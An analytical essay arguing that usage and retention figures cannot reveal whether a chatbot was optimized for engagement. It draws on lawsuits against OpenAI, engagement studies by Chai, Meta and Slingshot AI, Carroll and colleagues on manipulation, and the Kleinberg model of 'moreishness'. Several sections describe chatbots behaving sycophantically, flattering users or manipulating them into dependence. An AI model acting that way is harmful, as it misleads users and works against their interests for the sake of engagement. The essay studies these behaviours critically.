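# Why usage and retention data cannot show whether a chatbot was optimized for engagement

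## What usage figures measure and what people infer from them

Usage data are a developer's records of when people open its chatbot, how many messages they send, how long they stay and whether they come back. Engagement is the amount and frequency of that use, regardless of its cause or its value to the user. Two opposed claims about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, depend on how one interprets these records. OpenAI treats people returning to ChatGPT as a sign that they find it useful. Several US states and private plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people engaged and make them dependent on it.

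### The dispute over ChatGPT

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. For example, an agent that books a doctor's appointment saves the user from opening the app. On the same day, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions.

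OpenAI still uses usage data as evidence, however. It also tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The page still carried that sentence in June 2026. The reasoning behind it is that if ChatGPT really helps someone, that person will want more from it and keep paying for a subscription. This may well be true of many users. But OpenAI infers the reverse, that people who return have been helped, and this inference is safe only if little else brings people back.

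On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia made the opposing claim in consumer protection suits against OpenAI, each filed in the state's own courts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which earns users' trust. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite the models' mimicry of human emotion and their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. Arizona specifically alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage prolonged engagement,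 including among minors, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

The eight suits should probably be counted as one argument on this point, because the states share the same counsel and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints.

In June 2026, the litigation and advocacy group Tech Justice Law sued OpenAI over the death of a user named Alice, who had confided in GPT-4o, a model added to ChatGPT in 2024. The lawyers wrote in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that "OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximize engagement: to keep users talking, foster emotional dependency". Florida also sued OpenAI that month. According to the Miami Herald, the state's lawyers argued that OpenAI made the chatbot act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximize engagement and subscription revenue.

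The plaintiffs have yet to prove any of these allegations. OpenAI answered the October suits by listing safeguards, including parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. The part of its reply quoted in the newsletter Platformer's report, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), does not cite return visits in its defense.

### The measures

An invented example shows what the common usage measures count. Suppose that 1,000 people try a chatbot for the first time on the same day, day 0, and that the developer follows them from day 1 to day 30. Of the 1,000:

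- 100 use it every day;
- 300 use it on 8 of the 30 days, or about twice a week;
- 200 use it on 3 of the 30 days;
- 400 never open it again.

On day 30 itself, 180 people are active: all 100 of the daily users, 70 of those who visit about twice a week and 10 of the occasional ones. Over the 30 days, the group has 9,000 sessions, sends 54,000 messages and spends 72,000 minutes with the chatbot.

A session is one continuous period of use. Because people seldom say when they have finished, analysts usually end a session after a fixed period without activity, often 30 minutes. Session length is the average number of minutes per session. Messages per session is the average number of messages the user sends in a session. Chatbot researchers sometimes call this mean conversation length, as in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues,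 2023).

The other measures count people. Daily active users are the number of different people who use the product on a given day, and monthly active users are the number who use it at least once in a month. Someone who comes on 20 days counts once in the monthly figure and 20 times across the daily ones. Companies divide the average daily figure by the monthly one to get a rough gauge of habit. Retention is the share of a starting group who are active again after a set time. Irvine and colleagues define day-30 retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

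| Measure | Calculation for the invented group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 72,000 minutes ÷ 9,000 sessions | 8 minutes |
| Messages per session | 54,000 messages ÷ 9,000 sessions | 6 |
| Daily active users (average) | (100 × 30 + 300 × 8 + 200 × 3) ÷ 30 days | 200 |
| Monthly active users | 100 + 300 + 200 | 600 |
| Daily-to-monthly ratio | 200 ÷ 600 | 33% |
| Day-30 retention | 180 ÷ 1,000 | 18% |

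The ratio of 33% means that people who came back at all did so on an average of 10 days out of 30, but hardly anyone in the group is close to that average. The 100 daily users are a tenth of the people who started and account for half of all the days of use (3,000 out of 6,000).

The ratio and the retention rate also have different denominators. The 400 people who left are not counted in the ratio, but they lower the retention rate. A product that most people abandon and a few use every day can therefore have a high ratio and poor retention. The ratio also depends on which days the month includes. If the month ran from day 0 to day 29, it would include the day everyone tried the chatbot. Monthly active users would rise from 600 to 1,000, average daily users would rise to about 227, and the ratio would fall to 23%, even though nobody had used the chatbot any differently.

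Comparisons between published figures need care for similar reasons. Irvine and colleagues ran their tests at different hours and times of year, with a changing population of users. They decided that the absolute results might not be comparable between tests, so they reported only the change relative to a baseline version running at the same time.

Every number in the table is calculated from dates, times and counts, which don't show why a person opened the chatbot or what came of it. People infer both, and their inferences differ. OpenAI reads a return visit as a sign of usefulness. Irvine and colleagues, who worked on chatbots for entertainment, assumed that people who find the responses captivating will talk for longer and are more likely to return. The plaintiffs argue that people keep talking because they have become emotionally dependent. A person who opens a chatbot every evening for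 a month adds the same 30 days to the record whichever explanation is true.

### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text through pretraining on a very large body of writing. It gets most of its manner from later training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in some detail for GPT-4o. OpenAI first fine-tuned the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scored them with several reward signals and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is a score that may represent correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behavior,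 or whether users like the response. The choice of signals and the weight of each shape the model's final behavior.

An update to a chatbot usually combines many small changes to its training. OpenAI tested the changes separately, merged them into one candidate model, and reviewed it using standard sets of test questions, hands-on use by its own experts, and safety checks. If the candidate still looked better, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. The results it compared included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and "usage patterns". The company then decided whether to launch. It made a bad decision in April 2025, when it released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later.

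Engagement could enter this process at several points. A developer could make it a reward signal by scoring responses on whether the user kept talking. It could keep or drop a small training change based on how session length changed in a test. It could also launch one candidate over another because more test users came back. OpenAI's mention of usage patterns indicates that the people who made its launch decisions in 2025 saw some kind of usage data. The company did not specify which patterns it meant or how much they counted relative to the ratings and preferences.

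One chatbot is publicly known to have been optimized for engagement. Irvine and colleagues worked with Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and wrote that engagement and entertainment were the properties to optimize. In one version of their method, they labeled a response as engaging if the user sent another message after it. They trained a reward model, a second network that predicts such labels, on millions of responses. When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The reward model did not change the chatbot's own network.

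Chai Research then used A/B tests to decide which reward models were worth pursuing. The researchers first measured mean conversation length in a short test, usually lasting twelve hours. If a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test with two groups of at least 10,000 new users each and recorded daily use for thirty days. The method raised mean conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. The work dates from 2023 and concerns a small model built for casual chat, so it is no guide to what OpenAI did. It does show that a developer can optimize for engagement both when scoring responses and when choosing between versions. Outsiders know that Chai Research did so because its researchers described the labels and the tests, and could not have learned this from the finished app's retention rate.

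### Two separate questions

When people argue about usage figures, they often treat whether users benefit and whether the developer selected the model for engagement as the same question.

User benefit is how much better off a person is for using the chatbot than they would have been without it. A person benefits if the chatbot helps them understand a lab result in five minutes when they would otherwise have worried about it for a week. Someone who spends a pleasant hour with the chatbot may still be worse off if they would otherwise have called a friend.

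Whether a chatbot was optimized for engagement depends on what its developer did. The developer chose the reward signals, kept some changes and discarded others, and approved a launch. The chatbot was optimized for engagement if the developer decided which options to keep based partly on their effect on engagement.

Whether a developer optimized a chatbot for engagement and whether the chatbot helps or harms its users are separate questions. A developer might keep a new version because more people came back on day 30, and they might have come back because its answers were more accurate. In that case, the developer selected for engagement and its users benefited. Another developer might never look at usage data, train its model heavily on users' ratings, and end up with a sycophantic model that harms some people. OpenAI observed that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. This complicates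 the states' use of sycophancy as evidence, because a sycophantic model may result from a plan to raise engagement or from a developer's trust in ratings.

OpenAI's sentence about return visits concerns whether users benefit. The sentence about GPT-4o in the Carrier complaint concerns whether the model was selected for engagement, although the plaintiffs in these cases also allege a great deal of harm. A court could find that ChatGPT injured someone without finding that anyone at OpenAI had tried to increase engagement.

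In the invented group, 180 people were active on day 30. We can't tell whether they benefited without knowing what they did with the chatbot and what they would have done without it. Whether the developer selected for engagement depends on whether anyone compared that number with another version's and chose accordingly. Investigators have started to ask for company documents that might bear on this. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent OpenAI a subpoena that covers user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

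## What it means for a chatbot to be optimized for engagement

A chatbot was optimized for engagement if its developer would have chosen a different option during training or at launch had the options' effects on engagement been different. Everything else about the options, including accuracy, cost and users' ratings, is assumed to stay the same. An option can be a single response that training rewards, a change to the training recipe, a finished model, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation). A developer that chooses by approval ratings may raise engagement indirectly, but its chatbot meets the definition only if engagement figures also affect the choice.

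Suppose a developer has two candidate models, A and B. Testers rate A's helpfulness at 80 out of 100 and B's at 78. In a trial, 18% of A's users and 21% of B's are active on day 30. The developer adds each model's two numbers, gets 98 for A and 99 for B, and launches B. If B's retention had been 19%, its total would have been 97 and the developer would have launched A. B was therefore optimized for engagement, even though helpfulness made up most of its score.

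A chatbot can be optimized for engagement even if engagement alone would not have been a sufficient reason to choose it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention for both people and AI systems, and gives the example of Alice, who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits, but all three are reasons for the gift. Similarly, a launch team may approve a model only because it combines good accuracy, low cost and high retention. Retention is then part of the reason that users have that model.

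Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Almost any company would withdraw a chatbot if four-fifths of its users left, so almost every commercial chatbot would qualify. Even the less engaging of two models can qualify. If the developer in the example gives retention half the weight, it launches A, by 89 to 88.5, but a retention of 23% for B would have reversed the decision, so A meets the definition. It is more useful to treat optimization for engagement as a matter of degree, and to ask how large a difference in engagement would have changed the decision. That difference is very large for a company that reacts only to a collapse in usage, but it can be a fraction of a percentage point for one that always launches the version with the highest retention.

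### Results, intentions and manipulation

A chatbot can have high engagement even if its developer didn't select for it. If someone builds a chatbot to translate official letters and picks the most accurate model, people may use it daily because they get letters daily. Server speed also affects engagement. When Irvine and colleagues delayed a Chai Research chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

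An intention to hook people is also a separate matter. According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, destroying Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

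The same test applies to a firm that launches a model for its high retention, knowing that some users will become dependent on it. The firm intended the retention, because another model with the same retention would have suited it equally well. It would not have been satisfied with a model that caused the same dependence but had poor retention, so the dependence was a side effect, though one the firm foresaw. If the firm was counting on dependence to bring people back, however, then it intended the dependence too, because Ward and colleagues treat the necessary steps toward a goal as intended. Selecting for engagement therefore shows that a firm wanted more engagement, but not whether it wanted to hook anyone. Conversely, an executive may write in an email that users should be hooked while the team that picks the models looks only at accuracy.

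The Carrier complaint alleges in one sentence that OpenAI selected GPT-4o for engagement and meant to foster dependency, but evidence for the first claim would not by itself prove the second.

Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe it along four lines:

- incentive, meaning that influencing people raises the system's reward in training;
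- intent, meaning that something like planning connects the system's behavior to an objective;
- covertness, meaning that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them;
- harm.

Training a model on engagement can create an incentive for manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues argue that such an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary. A system may have too little data or training to learn to act on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits from novels and other writing in its pretraining data, without any engagement reward. Influence can also be welcome. A system that orders math exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and the students may have asked for that.

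A chatbot's manipulative behavior is still some evidence of how its developer trained it. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. They add that a company can push a system toward manipulation without directly rewarding long-term engagement, because repeated retraining and tuning may favor whatever raises profits. This is one reason the definition should include how a company chooses between versions, as well as the reward signals within a single training run.

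### The Chai study and later practice

In the 2023 Chai study, a chatbot generated four drafts of each reply and a reward model picked one. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Irvine and colleagues had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data made it dull.

The researchers tried several targets for the reward model. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days, gave another group the same chatbot with no reward model, and compared the results.

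| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it isn't certain that the third version beat the second, though both clearly beat the first. The paper's abstract reports a 70% gain in conversation length, but the largest gain in its tables is 51%, from a reward model trained on 12 million responses.

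Irvine and colleagues judged every reward model by conversation length and retention, and would have preferred a different one if those results had been different. Engagement therefore affected the choice of reward model, whatever that model had learned to predict. This includes the version that predicted whether users would accept a reply, even though its target sounds like a measure of satisfaction and it barely lengthened conversations.

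GPT-J is now a very old model and the study is mainly of historical interest, but the practice continued. *Blending Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper by Lu, Liu and colleagues at Chai Research, compared chatbots by retention and time spent, again over thirty days and with at least 10,000 users in each group. The small models compared still used the 2023 method of choosing replies. The researchers favored a blend in which one of three small models, picked at random, wrote each reply. This blend beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both measures.

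Meta has published more recent accounts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and states that the models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main reward came from people whom Meta trained to rank replies by how engaging they were. Meta then ran week-long A/B tests to measure how regularly and how much people used the chatbot. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch raised engagement. The team also switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it did better in these tests, raising regularity of use by 1.5% in a direct comparison. They would presumably have kept the old algorithm if it had done better, and the definition requires this kind of dependence on engagement.

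Those characters are for entertainment and company, but Meta has also used engagement to choose between versions of a tool-using assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They ran it on each candidate version's replies to 4,832 fixed conversations, before any user had tried that version, and converted the scores into a forecast of engagement over a week. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the forecast and the experimental result never showed clear changes in opposite directions. Meta used the forecast to select among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and to tune system prompts, but still based launch decisions on randomized experiments.

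Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health support chatbot Ash, has selected the chatbot's system prompts by next-day retention. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents studied recent conversations and drafted new prompts, clinical experts reviewed the drafts, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. The company excluded any prompt that did worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, then adopted the one that raised retention the most, or kept the old prompt if none raised it. After eight rounds, the researchers estimated that retention had risen by 13% in total, correcting for the fact that winning prompts tend to owe part of their lead to luck.

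Slingshot AI later trained the model behind Ash as well. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that retention was a poor training signal on its own, because a single reply hardly changes whether someone returns days later. Choosing replies by predicted return raised predicted retention less than half as much as choosing them by a mix of 26 signals, which included users' insights, appreciation and agreement. In a live A/B test, the model trained on the mix raised both retention and signs of therapeutic progress.

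### Four cases and a failed attempt

Applying the definition should not require judging whether users benefit. The four invented cases below cover every combination of answers to the two questions.

| | Users are better off | Users are not better off |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer selected for engagement** | The maker of a support chatbot keeps the prompt with the highest retention. People return because its advice is more practical. | The maker of a companion chatbot keeps the version with the longest sessions. They are longer because it makes people feel guilty for leaving. |
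| **The developer did not select for engagement** | The maker of a language tutor keeps the version whose students do best on a test. | The maker of a general assistant keeps the version that users rate highest. It flatters them into bad decisions. |

All four chatbots could have a day-30 retention of 30%, so that figure cannot place a chatbot in either a row or a column.

Ash clearly belongs in the top row, because Slingshot AI's researchers have described how they selected its prompts. Its column is less certain. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues defend retention as a stand-in for benefit because a return visit is easy to log, users have to come back before longer-term effects can be measured, and heavier use of Ash goes with greater improvement on a depression questionnaire. That last link is a correlation, and people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a routine. Van Swearingen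 and Hull (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, tracked changes in how well Ash users were functioning over their first four weeks. They work for Slingshot AI and call their data preliminary. Comparing the same people before and after can't show how they would have done without Ash. Ash can reasonably go in the left column for now, but with much less confidence than in the top row.

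A chatbot can be optimized for engagement and still fail to keep its users. Suppose a startup rewards its model for long sessions, and the resulting chatbot ends every reply with a question. Users find this tiresome, and most of them leave within a week. The chatbot was still optimized for engagement, because the startup kept the responses it expected to lengthen sessions. An outsider who saw only the low usage would probably guess that it wasn't.

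Meta had a milder failure of this kind. In its A/B test, the twelfth version of the character model barely changed how regularly people used it (+0.05%) and reduced how much they used it by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to training that had pushed the model too far toward replies the reward model scored highly. On users' conversations, the reward model rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. The new version also used far more emojis.

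In these failures, the developer could not have used the real effect on engagement to guide the training, because nobody knew it yet. The developer used an estimate, which was wrong. The "effect on engagement" in the definition therefore has to mean the effect as the developer measured or predicted it at the time.

### Two firms that choose the same model

Suppose that two firms have the same three candidate models and the same test results.

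| Candidate | Rated helpfulness (out of 100) | Day-30 retention in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 71 | 15% |
| Model 2 | 84 | 22% |
| Model 3 | 78 | 19% |

Suppose one firm chooses which model to launch by retention alone, another chooses by rated helpfulness alone, and both launch Model 2. They charge the same price and advertise in the same way. Each user of the first firm's chatbot has a counterpart who behaves identically with the second firm's, opening it at the same times and sending the same number of messages.

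The two sets of usage records are then identical, so any statistic an analyst calculates will be the same for both, however long or detailed the records are. Yet only the first firm's chatbot was optimized for engagement. If Model 3, which neither firm launched, had had a retention of 25%, the first firm would have launched it and the second would still have launched Model 2. Whether a chatbot was optimized for engagement depends on how the firm chose it, and the usage records begin after that choice.

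Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that scores a point whenever the viewer watches what it shows. The viewer likes either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference as well as anything addictive. The recommender can get a perfect score by showing what the viewer likes or by showing only addictive videos. These two strategies treat the viewer differently, but they are scored by the same criterion and produce the same record of watching. The two firms also have identical usage records, but they treat users the same way under different criteria.

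The two firms probably agree only because they make a single choice. Real training involves a great many choices, and selecting for retention would probably not lead to the same option as selecting for helpfulness every time. The finished models would then differ, and so would their records. This difference doesn't help an outsider much, because the outsider has only one firm's records and doesn't know what model the other criterion would have produced.

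Reading a chatbot's instructions may not show whether it was optimized for engagement either. One of the changes Slingshot AI kept for its effect on retention was called "Honest over agreeable". After eight rounds, the system prompt for its chatbot, Ash, included instructions to let users decide how deep a conversation should go, to give practical advice when they wanted it, and to drop a subject when they asked. A clinician who had never seen retention data could have written the same instructions.

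### Whether the difference matters

Both firms' users get the same replies from Model 2 and are equally well off, whatever each firm's reason for choosing it. But the reason affects which model they get next. Suppose that both firms now consider Model 4, with a helpfulness of 88 and a retention of 21%, and Model 5, with a helpfulness of 80 and a retention that flattery has raised to 27%. The firm that selects for helpfulness launches Model 4, and the firm that selects for retention launches Model 5. No one could have predicted this difference by inspecting only Model 2.

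Slingshot AI's simulations suggest that a choice like this is realistic. When Zhu, Cahn and colleagues selected replies only for how likely users were to agree with them, the gain in predicted retention was 95% of the gain from the full mix of signals, but the chatbot became sycophantic. These results depend on simulated users and on a model's forecast of who would return. If they are roughly right, a firm that looks only at retention has little reason to prefer the less sycophantic version. In the fourth round of prompt tests on real users, a prompt called "Conversational brevity" had acceptable retention but failed the sycophancy check, because 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the existing prompt.

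*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly argues that correcting a system's behavior can improve its replies but doesn't remove the conflict between the developer's interest in engagement and its duty of loyalty to users. The developer makes every later decision under that conflict. On this view, finding no problems in the current model gives only limited reassurance about the next one, unless the reviewer also knows how the developer will choose it.

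The history also determines whether a developer's public claims are true. If both firms say that they do not optimize for engagement, the helpfulness firm is telling the truth and the retention firm is not, although they offer the same chatbot. A firm that picked its models by day-30 retention could truthfully repeat OpenAI's statement that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, even though its chatbot had been optimized for engagement. OpenAI does track return visits, but it could do so without using them to choose models, and its statement leaves open whether it has ever used a return rate to decide which of two models to launch.

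## How different explanations produce the same usage data

Econometricians call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data of a given kind. The two firms' different reasons for launching Model 2 are an example. The same problem arises with user benefit, because people who gain a great deal from a chatbot can leave the same record of sessions as people who gain almost nothing.

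### Observational equivalence and identification

*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) defines a structure as a complete explanation of some data, consisting of the probabilities of the hidden quantities and the rules by which those quantities produce what an investigator can observe. It defines a model as the set of structures that the investigator considers possible. Each structure produces exactly one probability distribution of the observable data, which gives the long-run frequency of every possible result.

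Two structures are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of observed data. A quantity, such as user benefit, is identified in a model if it has the same value in every structure in the model that is equivalent to the true one. If its value differs among those structures, data of that kind cannot show which value is right.

Suppose a chatbot's log records only the length of each session, and every session consists of some minutes the user wanted and some minutes of drifting on. If the average session lasts 10 minutes, the log cannot show how much of that average was wanted time and how much was drift. Nine wanted minutes and one of drift would give the same average session length as one wanted minute and nine of drift.

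More sessions of the same kind don't help an analyst choose between the explanations. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divides inference into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution and then from that distribution to the behavior behind it. A larger sample improves only the first step. With a thousand sessions, an analyst might place the average somewhere between 9.5 and 10.5 minutes. A billion sessions would narrow that to almost exactly 10 without showing any more about how much of it was drift. A developer with hundreds of millions of users already knows the distribution of its session lengths about as well as anyone could, so logging more sessions won't reduce whatever doubt it still has about user benefit.

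An investigator can always get an answer by adding assumptions that narrow the model. For example, someone who assumes that people never drift will conclude that users wanted all 10 minutes. Koopmans and Reiersol warn against this, arguing that a model should be based on prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps on simplicity, but not on the researcher's wish to identify a particular quantity.

### A model of wanted and unwanted use

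Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned the distinction between wanted time and drift into a mathematical model. They had social media and video platforms in mind. The user receives one item after another, such as a post or a video, and has an impulsive side and a reflective side, which they label system 1 and system 2. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

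- Value (v) is the average worth of an item to a user who is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the user is still interested in more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item makes the user take another one on impulse.
- The outside option (W) is what the user gives up by spending time on one more item.

A user wants at least one item in a session, and after each wanted item there is a probability q that they want another. If they do, the expected number of wanted items still to come is the same as at the start. The expected total, N, is therefore 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q). If q is 0.9, the user wants ten items on average.

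Once users have had enough, they would like to leave, but they get the chance only when an item fails to trigger the impulse. With probability p they take one more item and then face the same risk again. If M is the expected number of these extra items, then M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). A moreishness of 0.5 gives one extra item on average, and 0.9 gives nine. The two parts together give:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

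A wanted item is worth v but costs the user W in time, for a net gain of v − W. An extra item also costs W and is worth nothing. Therefore:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Users know roughly how a visit will turn out, and they stay away if the expected benefit is negative.

Span and moreishness both lengthen sessions, but they have opposite effects on benefit as long as an item is worth more than the time it takes. Value doesn't appear in the formula for session length, so if every item became twice as good, people who already used the platform would stay exactly as long as before.

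### Two users with the same sessions

Two imaginary users, A and B, both have a v of 6 and a W of 1, and differ only in span and moreishness. The figures follow from the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected wanted items | 10 | 2 |
| Expected extra items | 1 | 9 |
| Expected session length | 11 | 11 |
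| Expected benefit | (5 × 10) − 1 = 49 | (5 × 2) − 9 = 1 |

User A gains 49 times as much as User B from their sessions, even though the two users' session lengths have the same distribution as well as the same average. For both users, 5% of sessions end after one item, 7% end after two, and about 14% go past twenty. The distributions match because session length plus one can be written as the sum of two independent waiting times, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in one of their proofs. One waiting time depends only on q and the other only on p, so exchanging the values of p and q doesn't change the distribution of the sum.

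A session can last for two items because the user wanted two, or because the user wanted one and took another on impulse. The probabilities of these are 4.5% and 2.5% for User A, and 2.5% and 4.5% for User B. In the log, two-item sessions make up 7% of each user's sessions.

An analyst who knew that the model was true could still work out from the 5% and 7% figures in the log that one of the two probabilities is 0.9 and the other is 0.5. But they couldn't tell which one is the span, however many more sessions they logged.

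This exact match depends on users being equally likely to lose interest after every item. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a version in which each item is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Users then stay for a set number of items and leave at the first chance after that, so p can be estimated from the spread of the longer sessions. An analyst who was sure that interest fades this way could tell a very moreish product from one that isn't.

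Even then, session lengths would not reveal the benefit. Suppose that W is 1 and p is 0.5 for two more users. For one, the first item is worth 2 and each later item is worth 10% less than the one before. For the other, the first item is worth 60 and each later item is worth half as much as the one before. Both choose to stay through the sixth item, and impulse keeps them for one more item on average. Their session lengths have the same distribution, but their expected benefits are about 3 and 112.

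### Two changes with the same test result

Kleinberg and colleagues give two examples of product changes that an A/B test of session length would not tell apart. Both start from a product with no moreishness. With illustrative values of q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1, that product has an average session length of 2 items and an expected benefit of 4.

In their Example 1, the platform finds better content, which raises span (q) to 0.6 and value (v) to 3.1. The average session grows to 2.5 items, and the benefit rises to 5.25. In Example 2, the platform only makes its content more moreish, raising p from 0 to one-third. The average session also grows to 2.5 items, but the benefit falls to 3.5. The A/B test shows a 25% increase in session length in both cases.

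An analyst could tell these two cases apart by the full distribution of session lengths, which the test also records, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose the original product has p = q = 0.5 and v = 6, so that sessions average 3 items and the benefit is 9. Raising the span to 0.9 turns every user into User A, and raising the moreishness to 0.9 turns every user into User B. The two tests then give identical results for every session, but the benefit rises to 49 in the first and falls to 1 in the second.

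Proposition 3.1 of the paper concerns a platform that keeps going in the direction of Example 2. The version with the longest sessions turns out to give users a benefit of exactly zero. Greater moreishness always lengthens the sessions of people who still visit, so the longest sessions come just before people would rather stay away. With the same starting values as before (q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1), the figures are:

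| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A developer who took longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction would see steady progress and then a sudden collapse. Real users differ and would not all leave at the same point, so the decline would probably be more gradual. The collapse also suggests that developers can learn something from users' decisions to visit that they cannot learn from session length.

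Many real changes probably add both quality and moreishness. In the paper's Example 3, value (v) rises with moreishness (p). If v rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 added to p, starting from the same product, the benefit climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.88. Average session length rises throughout, from 2 items to about 9.5. A developer could therefore correctly treat longer sessions as an improvement through a year of updates, then be wrong about the next update.

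Engagement can also be a consistently good guide to how much users benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the version with the longest sessions gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. This is the strongest argument for treating long sessions as a good sign, and the conditions may hold for many products. But to make that argument, a developer would need to know how moreish and valuable the content is, which session lengths don't show.

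### Harm without a harmful motive

The platform in this model wants to help its users. It can see how long they stay but not how much they benefit, so it treats session length as the best available measure of benefit and chooses the version with the longest sessions. If it can change only the product's moreishness, it ends up with a product that does its users no good.

A platform that cared only about revenue, and earned the same amount from every item, would choose the same version. In that case, even someone who could inspect both the finished product and the usage records could not tell the two motives apart. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about a browser extension that rearranges a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the extension had only data on the user's behavior, it too would favor whatever held the user's attention.

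Both platforms optimized for engagement, whatever their motives. But the model weakens the argument that if a product keeps people longer than they would like, its developer must have intended it to.

Good intentions are a less convincing explanation once a developer knows that its measure is unreliable. Li and colleagues, who built Meta's engagement forecast, write that engagement is not user welfare and that a system tuned toward it can reward needlessly long interactions. They also acknowledge that their training label, a return within six hours, doesn't show whether people came back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.

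### Preferences and irrationality

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer has to make some such assumption. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a computer program to infer what people want from what they do.

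In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a reward function describes how good each action is for a person in each situation. A planner describes how the person gets from those rewards to actual behavior, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can be defined to produce the observed behavior whatever the rewards are.

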